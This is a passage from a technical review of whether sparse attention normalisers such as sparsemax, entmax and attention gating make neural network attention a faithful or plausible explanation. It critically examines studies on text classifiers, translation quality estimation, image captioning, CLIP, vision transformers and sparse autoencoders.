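A student trained on 500 examples with learned explanations did better than one trained on 2,000 examples with any other kind of attention in the table. The gains were much smaller on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With 9,000 examples, learned coefficients gave 85.96%, practically the same as the 85.92% from equal coefficients.

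Fernandes and colleagues compared normalisers for the head coefficients on translation quality estimation, where a model predicts a quality score for a translation. The table gives the correlation between student and teacher scores for students trained on 4,200 examples. Without explanations, the correlation was 0.772.

| Normaliser for heads | Teacher's heads weighted equally | Learned coefficients |
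|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 0.819 | 0.863 |
| None | 0.778 | 0.800 |
| Softmax | 0.735 | 0.744 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.715 | 0.716 |

Sparsemax was clearly best, but its ability to produce zeros can't be the whole reason, since 1.5-entmax can also produce them and came last. With softmax or 1.5-entmax, the student did worse with explanations than without them. Much of the difference probably arises in the student, which uses the same normaliser to combine its own heads, since the scores vary widely even when the teacher's heads all count equally. One task and one training size are not enough evidence to recommend sparsemax for choosing heads in general.

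The learned explanations also agreed more closely with human judgement. On film reviews in which annotators had marked the words that justify the label, a marked word ranked above an unmarked one 73% of the time, against 68% when all heads counted equally. The best single head reached 75%, but finding it required the annotators' marks. Fernandes and colleagues warn against judging explanations by simulability alone, especially where the conclusions could affect society.

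### Finding translation errors

Quality estimation is a useful test case because a good explanation of a low score should identify the mistranslated words, which professional annotators can mark independently. Comparing the explanation with their marks measures only its plausibility, since the low score may have other causes.

Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues described their entry to a 2021 competition on this task in *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*. They got their best results without word-level training labels by multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector. This agrees with the evidence that attention weight alone doesn't fully measure a word's contribution.

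For the 2022 competition, the team added a layer that learns how much each attention head should contribute to the quality score. Treviso compares softmax and sparsemax versions of this layer, with two pretrained encoders and either a single explanation or an average over several heads. This gives four comparisons on each of two kinds of test data. The sparsemax version located errors better in three of the four comparisons on data where annotators had given each translation one overall score, but worse in all four on data where they had marked and graded individual errors. The differences were at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, so neither version has a real advantage in plausibility.

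Sparse coefficients were more useful for narrowing the search for good heads. One of the encoders has 384 heads, and testing each against human marks takes time. Across eight language pairs, the rank correlation between a head's coefficient and its agreement with the marks ranged from 0.21 to 0.53. The team took the 64 heads with the largest coefficients, but still needed human-marked validation data to pick the best five. Their submission came first for seven of the nine language pairs, but the competition compared complete systems, so it didn't measure how much the sparsity contributed.

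### Attention over images

With images, people can easily see whether attention covers the right object. In *Sparse and Structured Visual Attention*, Martins, Niculae and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent models to caption photographs, each divided into an 8-by-8 grid. They compared softmax, sparsemax and a new normaliser, TVmax, which extends fusedmax from neighbouring words to neighbouring cells, so that the cells within a region tend to get equal weight.

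Six people looked at 100 photographs and rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant the highlighted areas were to each word of the caption. They also rated the captions. The average scores were:

| Normaliser | Relevance of attention | Caption quality | Image area with zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.38 | 3.50 | 0% |
| Sparsemax | 3.89 | 3.71 | 34% |
| TVmax | 4.10 | 3.87 | 25% |

People clearly preferred the sparse maps. TVmax scored highest although it left out less of the image than sparsemax, so the shape of the selected regions seems to matter as well as the number of zeros. However, each model generated its own captions, and the models rank in the same order by relevance score and caption score. A map may seem more relevant partly because its word describes the picture better.

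The ratings also don't show that the excluded areas had no influence. The captioning models apply attention twice for each word, before and after updating the recurrent state. Martins and colleagues changed the normaliser only in the second step and kept softmax in the first for all three models, so every part of the image still reached the network.

Models also do not have to attend to the same things as people. In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) gave people blurred images and had them sharpen the regions they needed to answer a question. The leading attention models of the time seemed to attend to different regions from the ones people sharpened. People would probably give a faithful map of such a model a low relevance score, because they would be judging where the model should have attended.

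## Do sparse weights agree with measured word influence?

The guessing experiments don't show whether the words that receive attention weight influenced the model, because a reader can sometimes guess a prediction from words that hardly affected it. In 2021, Meister and colleagues tested this by comparing attention weights with measures of feature importance. They found no evidence that sparse attention identifies the influential words, and some signs that it does worse than softmax. This is the most direct evidence against using sparse attention as an explanation, but the detailed results are more mixed than the article's conclusion.

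### Models and measures

Meister and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier. One had a BiLSTM encoder, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions. The other had a small transformer encoder with two layers and one attention head. All three tasks had two classes:

| Dataset | Training texts | Test texts | BiLSTM accuracy | Transformer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 4,356 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
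| SST (film-review sentences) | 6,355 | 1,725 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 20 Newsgroups (topics) | 1,426 | 334 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

They compared softmax with sparsemax, and used sparsegen to vary the sparsity through its parameter λ.

Their gradient measure estimates how strongly the output f reacts to a small change in a word's input vector eᵢ:

g(xᵢ) = ‖∂f/∂eᵢ‖ / (‖∂f/∂e₁‖ + … + ‖∂f/∂eₙ‖).

The leave-one-out measure compares the prediction ŷ for the whole text with the prediction ŷ₋ᵢ after deleting word i:

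D(xᵢ) = |ŷ − ŷ₋ᵢ| / (|ŷ − ŷ₋₁| + … + |ŷ − ŷ₋ₙ|).

Suppose a three-word text gets a score of 0.90, and deleting each word in turn gives 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90. The changes are 0.40, 0.10 and 0. Dividing each by their total, 0.50, gives importances of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Neither measure shows whether a word counts for or against the prediction.

### Hidden states draw on many words

Attention selects hidden states, so a sparse selection points to a few words only if each hidden state depends mainly on one word. To test this, Meister and colleagues replaced the output in the gradient formula with the length of a hidden state. They then calculated the entropy of the resulting importances and divided it by log n, its maximum for n words. The result is 0 if one word has all the influence on the hidden state and 1 if all words have the same influence. The averages were:

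| Model | Normaliser | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer | Softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Most of these values are high. In a 200-word review, an entropy of 0.71 could mean that about 43 words have equal influence and the rest have none, or that one word has 42% of the influence and the other 199 share the rest equally. The measure therefore shows that many words contribute to a hidden state, but one word could still dominate. It also doesn't show whether the most influential word is the one at that position.

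This table gives little support for Meister and colleagues' suggestion that sparse attention may encourage more mixing, because sparsemax had the lower entropy in five of the six comparisons. Most of the differences are also smaller than the standard deviations, which range from 0.05 to 0.12.

A further experiment by Meister and colleagues gives better evidence that information can move between positions. They forced models to use attention weights very different from the original ones. With the BiLSTM's other parameters fixed, accuracy on IMDB fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they trained a new model to use equally different weights, accuracy stayed at 0.90. They infer that the new model had stored the information it needed in other hidden states.

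### A contradiction about λ

A sparse model could rely on only a few words even if its hidden states are mixed. Meister and colleagues therefore also calculated the entropy of the words' importance for the final prediction. This entropy was high in all their models, so they could not identify a small set of influential words.

They then correlated this entropy with λ:

| Model | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
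|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

A larger λ makes sparsegen sparser, as Meister and colleagues state. A negative correlation between λ and entropy therefore means that entropy fell as attention became sparser, so importance became concentrated on fewer words. Yet they conclude from the same figures that entropy rises with sparsity.

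The figures contradict the conclusion in both the preprint and the published version, and it is unclear from the text whether the signs or the interpretation is wrong. If the signs are correct, this result slightly favours sparse attention. A rank correlation measures how consistently entropy changed with λ but not by how much, so even −0.935 could reflect a tiny change. The finding that entropy was high in every model doesn't depend on the signs.

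### Agreement between weights and word importance

Jain and Wallace found only weak correlations between softmax weights and word importance. Meister and colleagues repeated the comparison with sparsegen on IMDB and found that the correlation tended to fall as λ rose and the weights became sparser. They call this surprising and suggest that sparsity may make attention a less faithful explanation.

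The appendix to the preprint compares softmax and sparsemax on all three datasets. These comparisons don't involve λ, so the contradiction doesn't affect them. Each cell gives the average correlation between attention weights and word importance, first with softmax and then with sparsemax:

| Model and measure | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, gradient | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
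| BiLSTM, leave-one-out | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| Transformer, gradient | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| Transformer, leave-one-out | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.30 |

Sparsemax lowered the correlation in seven comparisons and raised it in five, with an average change of −0.01. The largest drop, 0.23, was for the transformer on IMDB, and the largest rise, 0.20, was for the BiLSTM on SST. The correlation fell on average only on IMDB, the dataset for which the article plots the effect of λ. On the other two datasets, it rose by an average of 0.02 to 0.03. In the full table, therefore, switching to sparsemax neither reliably improved nor reliably reduced agreement with word importance, which is a weaker claim than the article's conclusion.

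### Ties lower the highest possible correlation

The type of correlation also puts sparse weights at a disadvantage. Meister and colleagues used Kendall's τ-b, which checks whether the attention weights and the gradient measure rank each pair of words in the same order. Two words that both have zero attention weight tie, so the pair can't count as an agreement. The gradient measure almost never gives two words exactly the same importance, so these ties keep the correlation below 1.

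Suppose attention picks exactly the most important words and ranks them perfectly. If a share s of the words in a long text has nonzero weight, τ-b is then about √(1 − (1 − s)²):

| Share of words with nonzero weight | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.31 |

The sparsemax transformer's correlation of 0.44 on IMDB would be the highest possible if the model kept 10% of the words, but mediocre if it kept most of them. Meister and colleagues don't report how many words their models kept, so it is unknown how much of the drop from 0.67 comes from ties. Ties could also explain some of the decline with rising λ, because more zeros lower the maximum possible correlation.

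The correlation is still correct, because a list of zeros contains no information about which excluded word mattered more. But people who use selective attention claim only that the selected words mattered and the others did not, and τ-b tests that claim poorly.

### Why agreement with hidden states rose

Meister and colleagues also measured the importance of the hidden states themselves. Agreement with attention was much higher here, and sparsemax usually raised it:

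| Model and measure | IMDB | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, gradient | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| BiLSTM, leave-one-out | 0.79 → 0.98 | 0.70 → 0.99 | 0.49 → 0.98 |
| Transformer, gradient | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Transformer, leave-one-out | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.16 → 0.25 |

They conclude that sparse attention may help to pinpoint influential hidden states, even though it doesn't pinpoint influential words. However, part of this rise is automatic, because a hidden state that can affect the output only through attention has zero importance by both measures when its weight is zero.

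Attention and importance therefore order every pair of one selected and one excluded position the same way. Suppose sparsemax selects 20 of 200 positions. There are 3,600 such pairs, and only 190 pairs within the selection. Pairs of excluded positions tie in both lists, so τ-b leaves them out. Even if the order within the selection were random, the correlation would average 0.95, so a value of 0.98 is only weak evidence that larger weights mean more influence among the selected positions.

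The transformer's leave-one-out results don't fit this explanation. If attention were the only route to the output, those correlations should also be close to 1 with sparsemax, but they are at most 0.25. Meister and colleagues don't explain the difference.

### Gradients and deletions are not the truth either

Low agreement with feature importance counts against attention only if the importance measure is right. Meister and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their two measures is a ground truth. In the softmax transformer on IMDB, attention correlated at 0.67 with gradients but only 0.20 with leave-one-out importance. This gap is twice the largest change caused by sparsemax.

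*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews the wider debate. It describes a comparison by Neely and colleagues, who found only slight agreement among several established explanation methods and concluded that researchers should not judge an explanation by its agreement with other methods. Bibal and colleagues also cite evidence that gradient methods can mislead, and they say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question.

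Even so, they cite Meister and colleagues as evidence that sparsity may make attention less faithful. Another survey, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), reports that sparsity reduced "plausibility". If that word means how convincing people find an explanation, this is a misreading, because Meister and colleagues included no human judgements in their experiments. They wrote that sparsity may make it "less plausible" to use attention as an explanation, meaning less justified. Neither survey mentions the comparisons in which sparsemax improved agreement.

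The result also covers only three tasks, all of which classify a single text. Bibal and colleagues describe work by Vashishth and colleagues in which attention explained predictions poorly on such tasks but better on translation and sentence-pair tasks. Meister and colleagues also did not test 1.5-entmax, which usually keeps more words than sparsemax. Keeping more words would raise the highest possible correlation, but it is unknown how well 1.5-entmax weights would agree with word importance.

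### Why guessing can succeed when correlation is low

Treviso and Martins found that attention gave readers better clues than gradients did, and Meister and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their preprint that sparsity helped in those experiments. Both groups used recurrent classifiers on IMDB and SST, so the models probably don't explain the different conclusions, but the tests measure different things.

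The correlation depends on every word in the text, including the many that have little effect on the guessing test. In a 280-word review, only 3.5% of all pairs of words include one of the top five. Attention weights could rank those five perfectly and still have a correlation near zero if they ordered the rest at random.

Attention weights can also help a reader guess the classifier's prediction without matching measured word importance. Suppose a review calls a film "slow and awful", and all the weight falls on "awful", whose hidden state also contains information from "slow". A reader who sees only "awful" correctly guesses "negative". But deleting "slow" would change the classifier's output, so the importance measure gives "slow" a nonzero score even though its attention weight is zero.

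Treviso suggests that attention worked better than gradients for guessing because attention is part of the decision, while gradients are computed afterwards. The correlations don't contradict this, since a component can take part in a decision without showing which words the decision depends on.

The two sets of results also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The normaliser made almost no difference to people's guesses on IMDB or to the translation results, and its effect on the correlations was small and inconsistent.

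### Making hidden states represent their own words

If mixed hidden states are the main problem, changing the normaliser can't solve it. Bibal and colleagues describe several attempts to change the hidden states instead. Tutek and Šnajder trained recurrent models to keep each hidden state close to the input vector of its own word. Mohankumar and colleagues made the hidden states within a text more different from each other. Both groups reported that attention became more faithful, and Mohankumar and colleagues reported that it also became more plausible.

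Sparse weights could be more informative in such models, because readers would learn more about a word when its position is excluded. The correlation experiments used ordinary encoders, so they don't test this combination.

### Testing explanations by removing or keeping words

Erasure tests come closer to what selective attention claims. Let r be the selected words and f(x) the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for text x. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) gives the two usual measures:

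- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r),
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone).

A high comprehensiveness score means the model relied on the selected words. A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means the selected words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was not good" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and sparsemax selects only "good". If the probability falls to 0.60 without "good", comprehensiveness is 0.30. If it falls to 0.05 with "good" alone, sufficiency is 0.85, which is very poor and means the selection leaves out something essential.

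The usual procedure for computing these measures favours softmax over sparse normalisers. It averages over the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words with a positive contribution. Softmax gives every word positive weight, so the last step keeps or removes the entire text. Keeping it gives a perfect sufficiency of zero, and removing it usually gives a high comprehensiveness. A sparse explanation does not get this advantage, because even its full selection leaves words out. Comparing equal numbers of words would avoid this bias, but each normaliser would still produce a different classifier, and some classifiers may be more sensitive to missing words.

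Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, also criticise these tests for treating all selected words alike. A word with a weight of 0.005 counts as much as one with a weight of 0.671. They instead mask random parts of each word's vector, in proportion to the word's importance, and found that this version was better at favouring the more faithful explanations.

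Treviso argues that an explanation need not always be comprehensive, because people usually explain an event by citing only its most relevant causes. Sufficiency is therefore the fairer standard for a short explanation.

As a next step, Meister and colleagues proposed evaluation on ERASER, a benchmark of annotated explanations. There still seems to be no direct comparison of softmax, sparsemax and 1.5-entmax on sufficiency and comprehensiveness in text classifiers.

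### A test in which the relevant part is known

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, avoided the need for an importance measure by building a task in which only one part of the input determines the label. Each input is a set of nine small photographs. One shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the model has to say which. The other eight show different kinds of object.

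The model scores each photograph separately, normalises the scores and classifies the weighted average. It never learns during training which photograph is relevant. Pandey and colleagues then measured how often the relevant photograph got the highest score. The average number of photographs with a weight above 0.01 is in the last column:

| What the model averages | Normaliser | Accuracy (%) | Relevant photograph ranked first (%) | Photographs with weight |
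|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw photographs | Softmax | 95.04 | 79.77 | 4.23 |
| Raw photographs | Sparsemax | 95.80 | 91.43 | 1.91 |
| Raw photographs | Spherical softmax | 95.17 | 91.07 | 2.61 |
| Hidden features | Softmax | 95.12 | 86.21 | 4.74 |
| Hidden features | Sparsemax | 94.23 | 85.54 | 2.46 |
| Hidden features | Spherical softmax | 95.07 | 91.34 | 4.75 |

When the model averaged raw photographs, sparsemax was nearly 12 points better than softmax at finding the relevant photograph. This advantage disappeared when the model averaged hidden features, as practical attention models do. On a simpler synthetic dataset, sparsemax reached 77.08% and softmax 77.80%.

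Sparsity alone doesn't explain the successes. With hidden features, spherical softmax did best although it spread its weight over as many photographs as ordinary softmax. Pandey and colleagues also tried penalising the entropy of softmax weights. With raw photographs, the penalty reduced the number of photographs that got weight from 4.23 to 3.49 but barely changed the share of correct first places, which was 79.97%.

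The softmax model that averaged raw photographs must have classified at least 15% of the inputs correctly while ranking an irrelevant photograph first. Pandey and colleagues show with synthetic data how this can happen. A model can learn to focus on the relevant part of the input for two of three classes and on the background for the third. The classifier then learns to predict the third class when the average looks like background. One such model reached 100% accuracy but focused on the relevant part only about 67% of the time.

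In that case, the weights correctly show that the model used the background. The test therefore measures whether attention falls on the evidence that determines the correct label, which is different from faithfulness. It also uses photographs that the model processes separately, so it leaves out the mixing of hidden states that makes text difficult.

### Sparser attention in other models

*Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports on graph networks that coordinate several agents, trained with a penalty on attention entropy to make attention sparser. The penalty made attention-based explanations more faithful, and they outperformed two other explanation methods. Sparser attention is therefore not always less faithful, but this result came from a training penalty, not a sparse normaliser, and the inputs were agents instead of words.

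*Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) tests how well CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, can locate objects. Using entmax with α = 1.2 in the last layer improved on softmax. Randomly dropping the same number of positions, a control that would also be useful for text, did not. Lowering the softmax temperature helped, but less than entmax. The benefit thus came from which positions entmax removed, although locating an object is not the same as showing what influenced a prediction.

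## Sparse attention as a map of connections inside a transformer

Tests of word influence measure which parts of the input a prediction depends on. Attention weights can also serve a narrower purpose, which is to show which positions inside a network pass information to which others. They can do this even though each hidden state may mix information from many words, because the map links positions rather than words. Researchers have recently trained language models to use as few of these links as possible. Others have used entmax in vision models, where it is easy to see which parts of an image a position reads from.

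### What a zero rules out

If a position has zero weight, nothing in its value vector reaches the query position through that head in that layer. This is exactly true, so the absence of a connection can be identified without a measure of importance.

But a single zero rules out very little. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so in a text of 64 tokens, information can move directly from the first position to the last through any of 144 heads. It can also go through one of the 62 positions in between, which adds 589,248 routes with a single stop (66 pairs of layers, 144 pairs of heads and 62 stops). A zero between the first and last positions in one head closes only one of the direct routes. The map becomes useful for tracing information only when nearly all the weights are zero.

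A nonzero weight shows that information can pass through a connection, but not that the prediction depends on it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers must test by removing or changing parts of the model.

### Training with a penalty on connections

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, further trained pretrained language models to remove connections. They kept softmax but multiplied each attention weight by a gate that is either 1 (open) or 0 (closed). The gate between a query q and a key k opens with probability sigmoid(q·k). Because these random binary choices have no useful derivative, training uses a standard smooth approximation.

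Adding up all the opening probabilities gives the expected number of open connections, N. The aim is to make N as small as possible while keeping the model's prediction loss L at or below a target L*. Training adjusts the model to reduce

N + μ(L − L*),

and adjusts μ at the same time:

- If the loss is above the target, μ rises, so accurate prediction counts for more.
- If the loss is below the target, μ falls, so closing gates counts for more.

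The strength of the penalty on open gates adjusts automatically during training. When the larger model's loss spiked after about 100,000 steps, the penalty weakened until the model recovered.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens per text | Original loss | Target loss | Connections left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 64 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo | 7 billion | 512 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

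Both models finished within 0.01 of their target losses. Draye and colleagues describe this as retaining the original loss, which is slightly generous because the targets correspond to perplexities about 2% and 4% higher than the originals. OLMo largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with 0.4% of its connections found 91.9% of planted facts, compared with 91.8% for a dense version.

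### How the gates differ from entmax

Entmax weights always sum to one, so every query must attend to at least one position. In a 64-token text, a left-to-right head has 2,080 possible connections, and an entmax head must keep at least 64 of them, or 3.1%. The gated GPT-2 keeps fewer than ten per head, so most queries attend to nothing. Draye and colleagues reject top-k attention for a similar reason, that even k = 1 would leave too many connections. They add that imposing a top-k limit directly on a trained model breaks its performance.

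Attention sinks may also have become rarer because a gated head can attend to no tokens at all. Attention to the first token stayed high through the later layers of the original GPT-2, but in the gated version it was close to zero from the sixth of the twelve layers onwards. This fits the idea that heads put unneeded attention weight on a sink.

A gate's chance of opening also depends on the absolute size of its score. With the running example (2.0, 1.5, 0.5, −1.0) and 64-dimensional queries and keys, the unscaled dot products are 16, 12, 4 and −8, so the first three gates are almost certain to open and the fourth is almost certain to stay closed. Subtracting 2 from every score would leave the softmax and entmax weights unchanged, but the first gate would then have a 50% chance of opening and the others less than 2% each.

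A position with a closed gate can still affect the other weights, because softmax normalises the weights before the gates act. Suppose only the second gate is open, and the second position has a weight of 0.323. Raising the first score by 1 would reduce this weight to 0.169, even if the first gate stayed closed. With sparsemax or entmax, a score affects the other weights only when it is above the threshold. An entmax zero therefore excludes a position more completely, although the gated model has far more zeros.

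The gated model's training loss also penalises every connection it keeps, whereas entmax adds no term that rewards dropping connections. There seems to be no study that trains the same language model both ways and compares the resulting circuits, so the gains from gating are not evidence that entmax would bring similar gains.

### Smaller circuits in a changed model

A circuit is a set of internal components that accounts for a particular behaviour. To find circuits, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts that call for different answers. One prompt reads "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13", so the next two digits should be above 63. The altered version starts in 1301. The search has three steps:

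1. Replace one component's activity on the first prompt with its activity on the altered prompt, and measure how much the model's preference for correct answers changes.
2. Rank all the components by this change.
3. Keep only the top-ranked components active and find the smallest number that preserves 90% of the original preference.

Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than the dense models. To copy a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the dense one needed 61. The 9 heads also had a clearer pattern, in which each token attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

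Part of this reduction occurs because the sparse models have 200 to 450 times fewer connections in total, which leaves far fewer for their circuits to use. The smaller number of heads is more informative, because the penalty depends on the number of connections and not directly on the number of heads.

In a second analysis, Draye and colleagues trained an additional network to break GPT-2's activity into features, such as a group that responds to "large", and traced the attention connections through which these features affect one another. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five connections in five heads of the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", while the dense model needed more than forty heads. Over ten such analyses, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer connections and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the effects.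 Computing time per analysis fell from several hours to several minutes because closed connections need no calculation. However, the method holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out the effect of closed positions on the softmax denominator.

The evidence that the circuits are readable comes from examples, the clearest of which is a tiny transformer that adds two-digit numbers. With the sparsity penalty, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits it has to add, and the next layer attends to the carry only when there is one. Without the penalty, attention spreads over the whole sum. Draye and colleagues counted components but did not test whether people understood the smaller circuits better.

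The sparse model also works differently from the original GPT-2. Only 40% to 50% of its most important heads on two tasks were also among the most important in the original. For individual connections, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues see this as an expected result of reorganising the computation. A circuit from the sparse model therefore cannot be assumed to explain the original, so a developer who wants the readable circuits has to use the sparse model.

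*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists the need to fine-tune a trained model as the main limitation of this approach. It compares the method with weight-sparse training, which sets most of a network's parameters to zero. Weight-sparse training also produces smaller circuits, but it lowers performance and takes much more computation than ordinary training.

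### Entmax in the last layer of CLIP

In *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, Zohra, Zhao and colleagues made a much smaller change. They used entmax (α = 1.2) in CLIP's last layer without retraining the model. CLIP divides an image into patches. To find objects, they compared each patch's final vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a horse" and gave the patch the best-matching label.

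They also varied what attention compares. Ordinary attention compares queries with keys, but comparing queries with queries, or values with values, makes a patch attend more to patches that resemble it. The table gives the average overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale to 100, for two image collections:

| CLIP model | Attention compares | VOC, softmax | VOC, entmax | ADE20K, softmax | ADE20K, entmax |
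|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Queries and keys | 13.35 | 23.25 | 1.74 | 2.16 |
| Smaller | Queries and queries | 33.21 | 42.58 | 5.69 | 12.90 |
| Smaller | Values and values | 45.27 | 42.52 | 13.20 | 12.72 |
| Larger | Queries and keys | 6.48 | 12.64 | 0.92 | 1.76 |
| Larger | Queries and queries | 6.11 | 17.52 | 0.94 | 4.55 |
| Larger | Values and values | 24.55 | 30.92 | 6.19 | 9.96 |

Entmax helped in five of the six settings. The exception was value comparison in the smaller model, where attention already fell mostly on the right object and entmax removed useful patches. That setting had the smaller model's highest softmax scores, which no entmax version beat. For the smaller model, the choice of what to compare mattered more than the normaliser.

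The attention maps are consistent with these scores. For a patch on a horse, softmax spread weight across the image, while entmax concentrated it on the horse's body and gave less to the rider and the background. Entmax raised the average weight on patches of the same class in every setting except the one where it lowered accuracy. The gains were largest when only the last one or two layers used entmax, and they shrank at higher α.

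In a second task, the model had to pick the correct description of an object from eleven. With query comparison, entmax raised the smaller model's accuracy from 9.96% to 17.50%. With ordinary attention, it lowered accuracy from 4.44% to 4.22%, both below the 9% expected from guessing.

A layer's residual connection carries each patch's existing hidden state forward, and attention weights do not describe this route. In the smaller model with ordinary attention, removing the last layer's residual connection raised the VOC score from 13.35 to 30.41 with softmax still in place, a larger gain than entmax achieved. The unwanted information had been reaching the output mainly through that connection.

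### Entmax in every layer of a vision transformer

In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) trained a small vision transformer from scratch with 1.5-entmax in all layers. Training used DINO, which needs no labels, and lasted 200 passes through about a million photographs. After training, Su froze the network and trained linear layers on its outputs to classify whole images or label their regions. Su compared entmax with two other modifications: four extra tokens for storing global information, and separate processing for patches and the token that represents the whole image.

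| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | VOC overlap | ADE20K overlap | Cityscapes overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 69.50 | 42.80 | 19.85 | 36.79 |
| Softmax, extra tokens | 70.03 | 44.34 | 19.52 | 36.00 |
| Softmax, separate processing | 70.04 | 46.22 | 20.51 | 36.45 |
| 1.5-entmax | 70.06 | 48.78 | 21.97 | 37.87 |

Entmax scored highest in every column, with the clearest gain on VOC. On three tests of estimating distance, its error was less than 1% lower than the softmax model's. Su tried only one small model and did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

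Su's pictures show cleaner object outlines with entmax, but they display the patches' hidden states, not the attention weights. They are evidence of better representations, but they don't directly show which patches the model attended to.

Su also found that good localisation was not enough for good segmentation. In the softmax model, the patch most similar to the whole-image token lay on the main object more often in early layers than in later ones, but segmentation from the early layers was much worse.

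### Does better localisation mean better explanation?

A model may recognise a horse by the grass around it, so an attention map that covers the horse is not necessarily faithful to how the model made its prediction. The CLIP and DINO studies measured how well the models found objects, but neither tested whether the patches with nonzero attention weight were the ones the prediction depended on.

*CanopyFormer* (2026) tested whether attention shows which patches a prediction depends on, using a network that marks forest in overhead images. An extra training term pulled attention onto forest and improved a measure of this alignment 22-fold. The researchers then removed patches in order of attention and recorded how far the forest score fell. As a control, they removed forest patches first, because a map that merely marks forest should do no better. Neither the original attention map nor the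 improved one ranked patches by how much the prediction depended on them. The paper calls the improvement "a gain in alignment, not faithfulness". The study used a training term rather than a sparse normaliser, but the same test would suit entmax models.

Localisation can still carry some information about what a model relies on. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which explains the answers of models that process images and text, warns that agreement with human attention does not guarantee faithfulness. In its deletion test, however, removing the image patches that people looked at lowered the model's confidence more than removing those with the highest raw attention weights.

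Some evidence also favours concentrated attention. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.39 between how concentrated a head's attention was and how well it did on tests that remove or restore patches. This supports choosing the more focused heads when explaining a vision model, but it does not show that making a diffuse head sparser would make it more faithful.

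### Sparsemax for choosing concepts

Sparse normalisers also appear in tools that analyse hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds a model's hidden state from a few vectors in a large learned dictionary. Researchers inspect what activates each vector and treat the vector as a concept, such as "swimming pool" or "tree". In many designs, researchers choose a number of concepts, K, that stays the same for every input.

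In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use sparsemax to determine how many concepts represent each input. The hidden state acts as the query, the dictionary supplies the keys and values, and the sparsemax weights determine the mixture. With a dictionary of 49,152 concepts for CLIP, the autoencoder used an average of 24 per ImageNet photograph.

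To test the concepts, Wang and colleagues rebuilt CLIP's hidden states from only the ten concepts most often active for each class. ImageNet accuracy was 22.17% with a conventional autoencoder, 39.73% after adding sparsemax, and 42.13% after also adding the attention design. Most of the gain therefore came from sparsemax. The concepts also scored 0.35 on a measure of whether each one responds to a single kind of image, compared with 0.16 for the best alternative.

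The reconstruction results were less clear. On GPT-2's hidden states, sparsemax had the lowest error at all four dictionary sizes, but its error rose from 0.005 to 0.038 when the dictionary doubled in size and fell to 0.004 when it doubled again. On images, a conventional autoencoder left 9.8% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12.9% for sparsemax. Some concepts were also muddled. For example, one that responded to a photograph of a footballer mixed short sleeves with similar colours.

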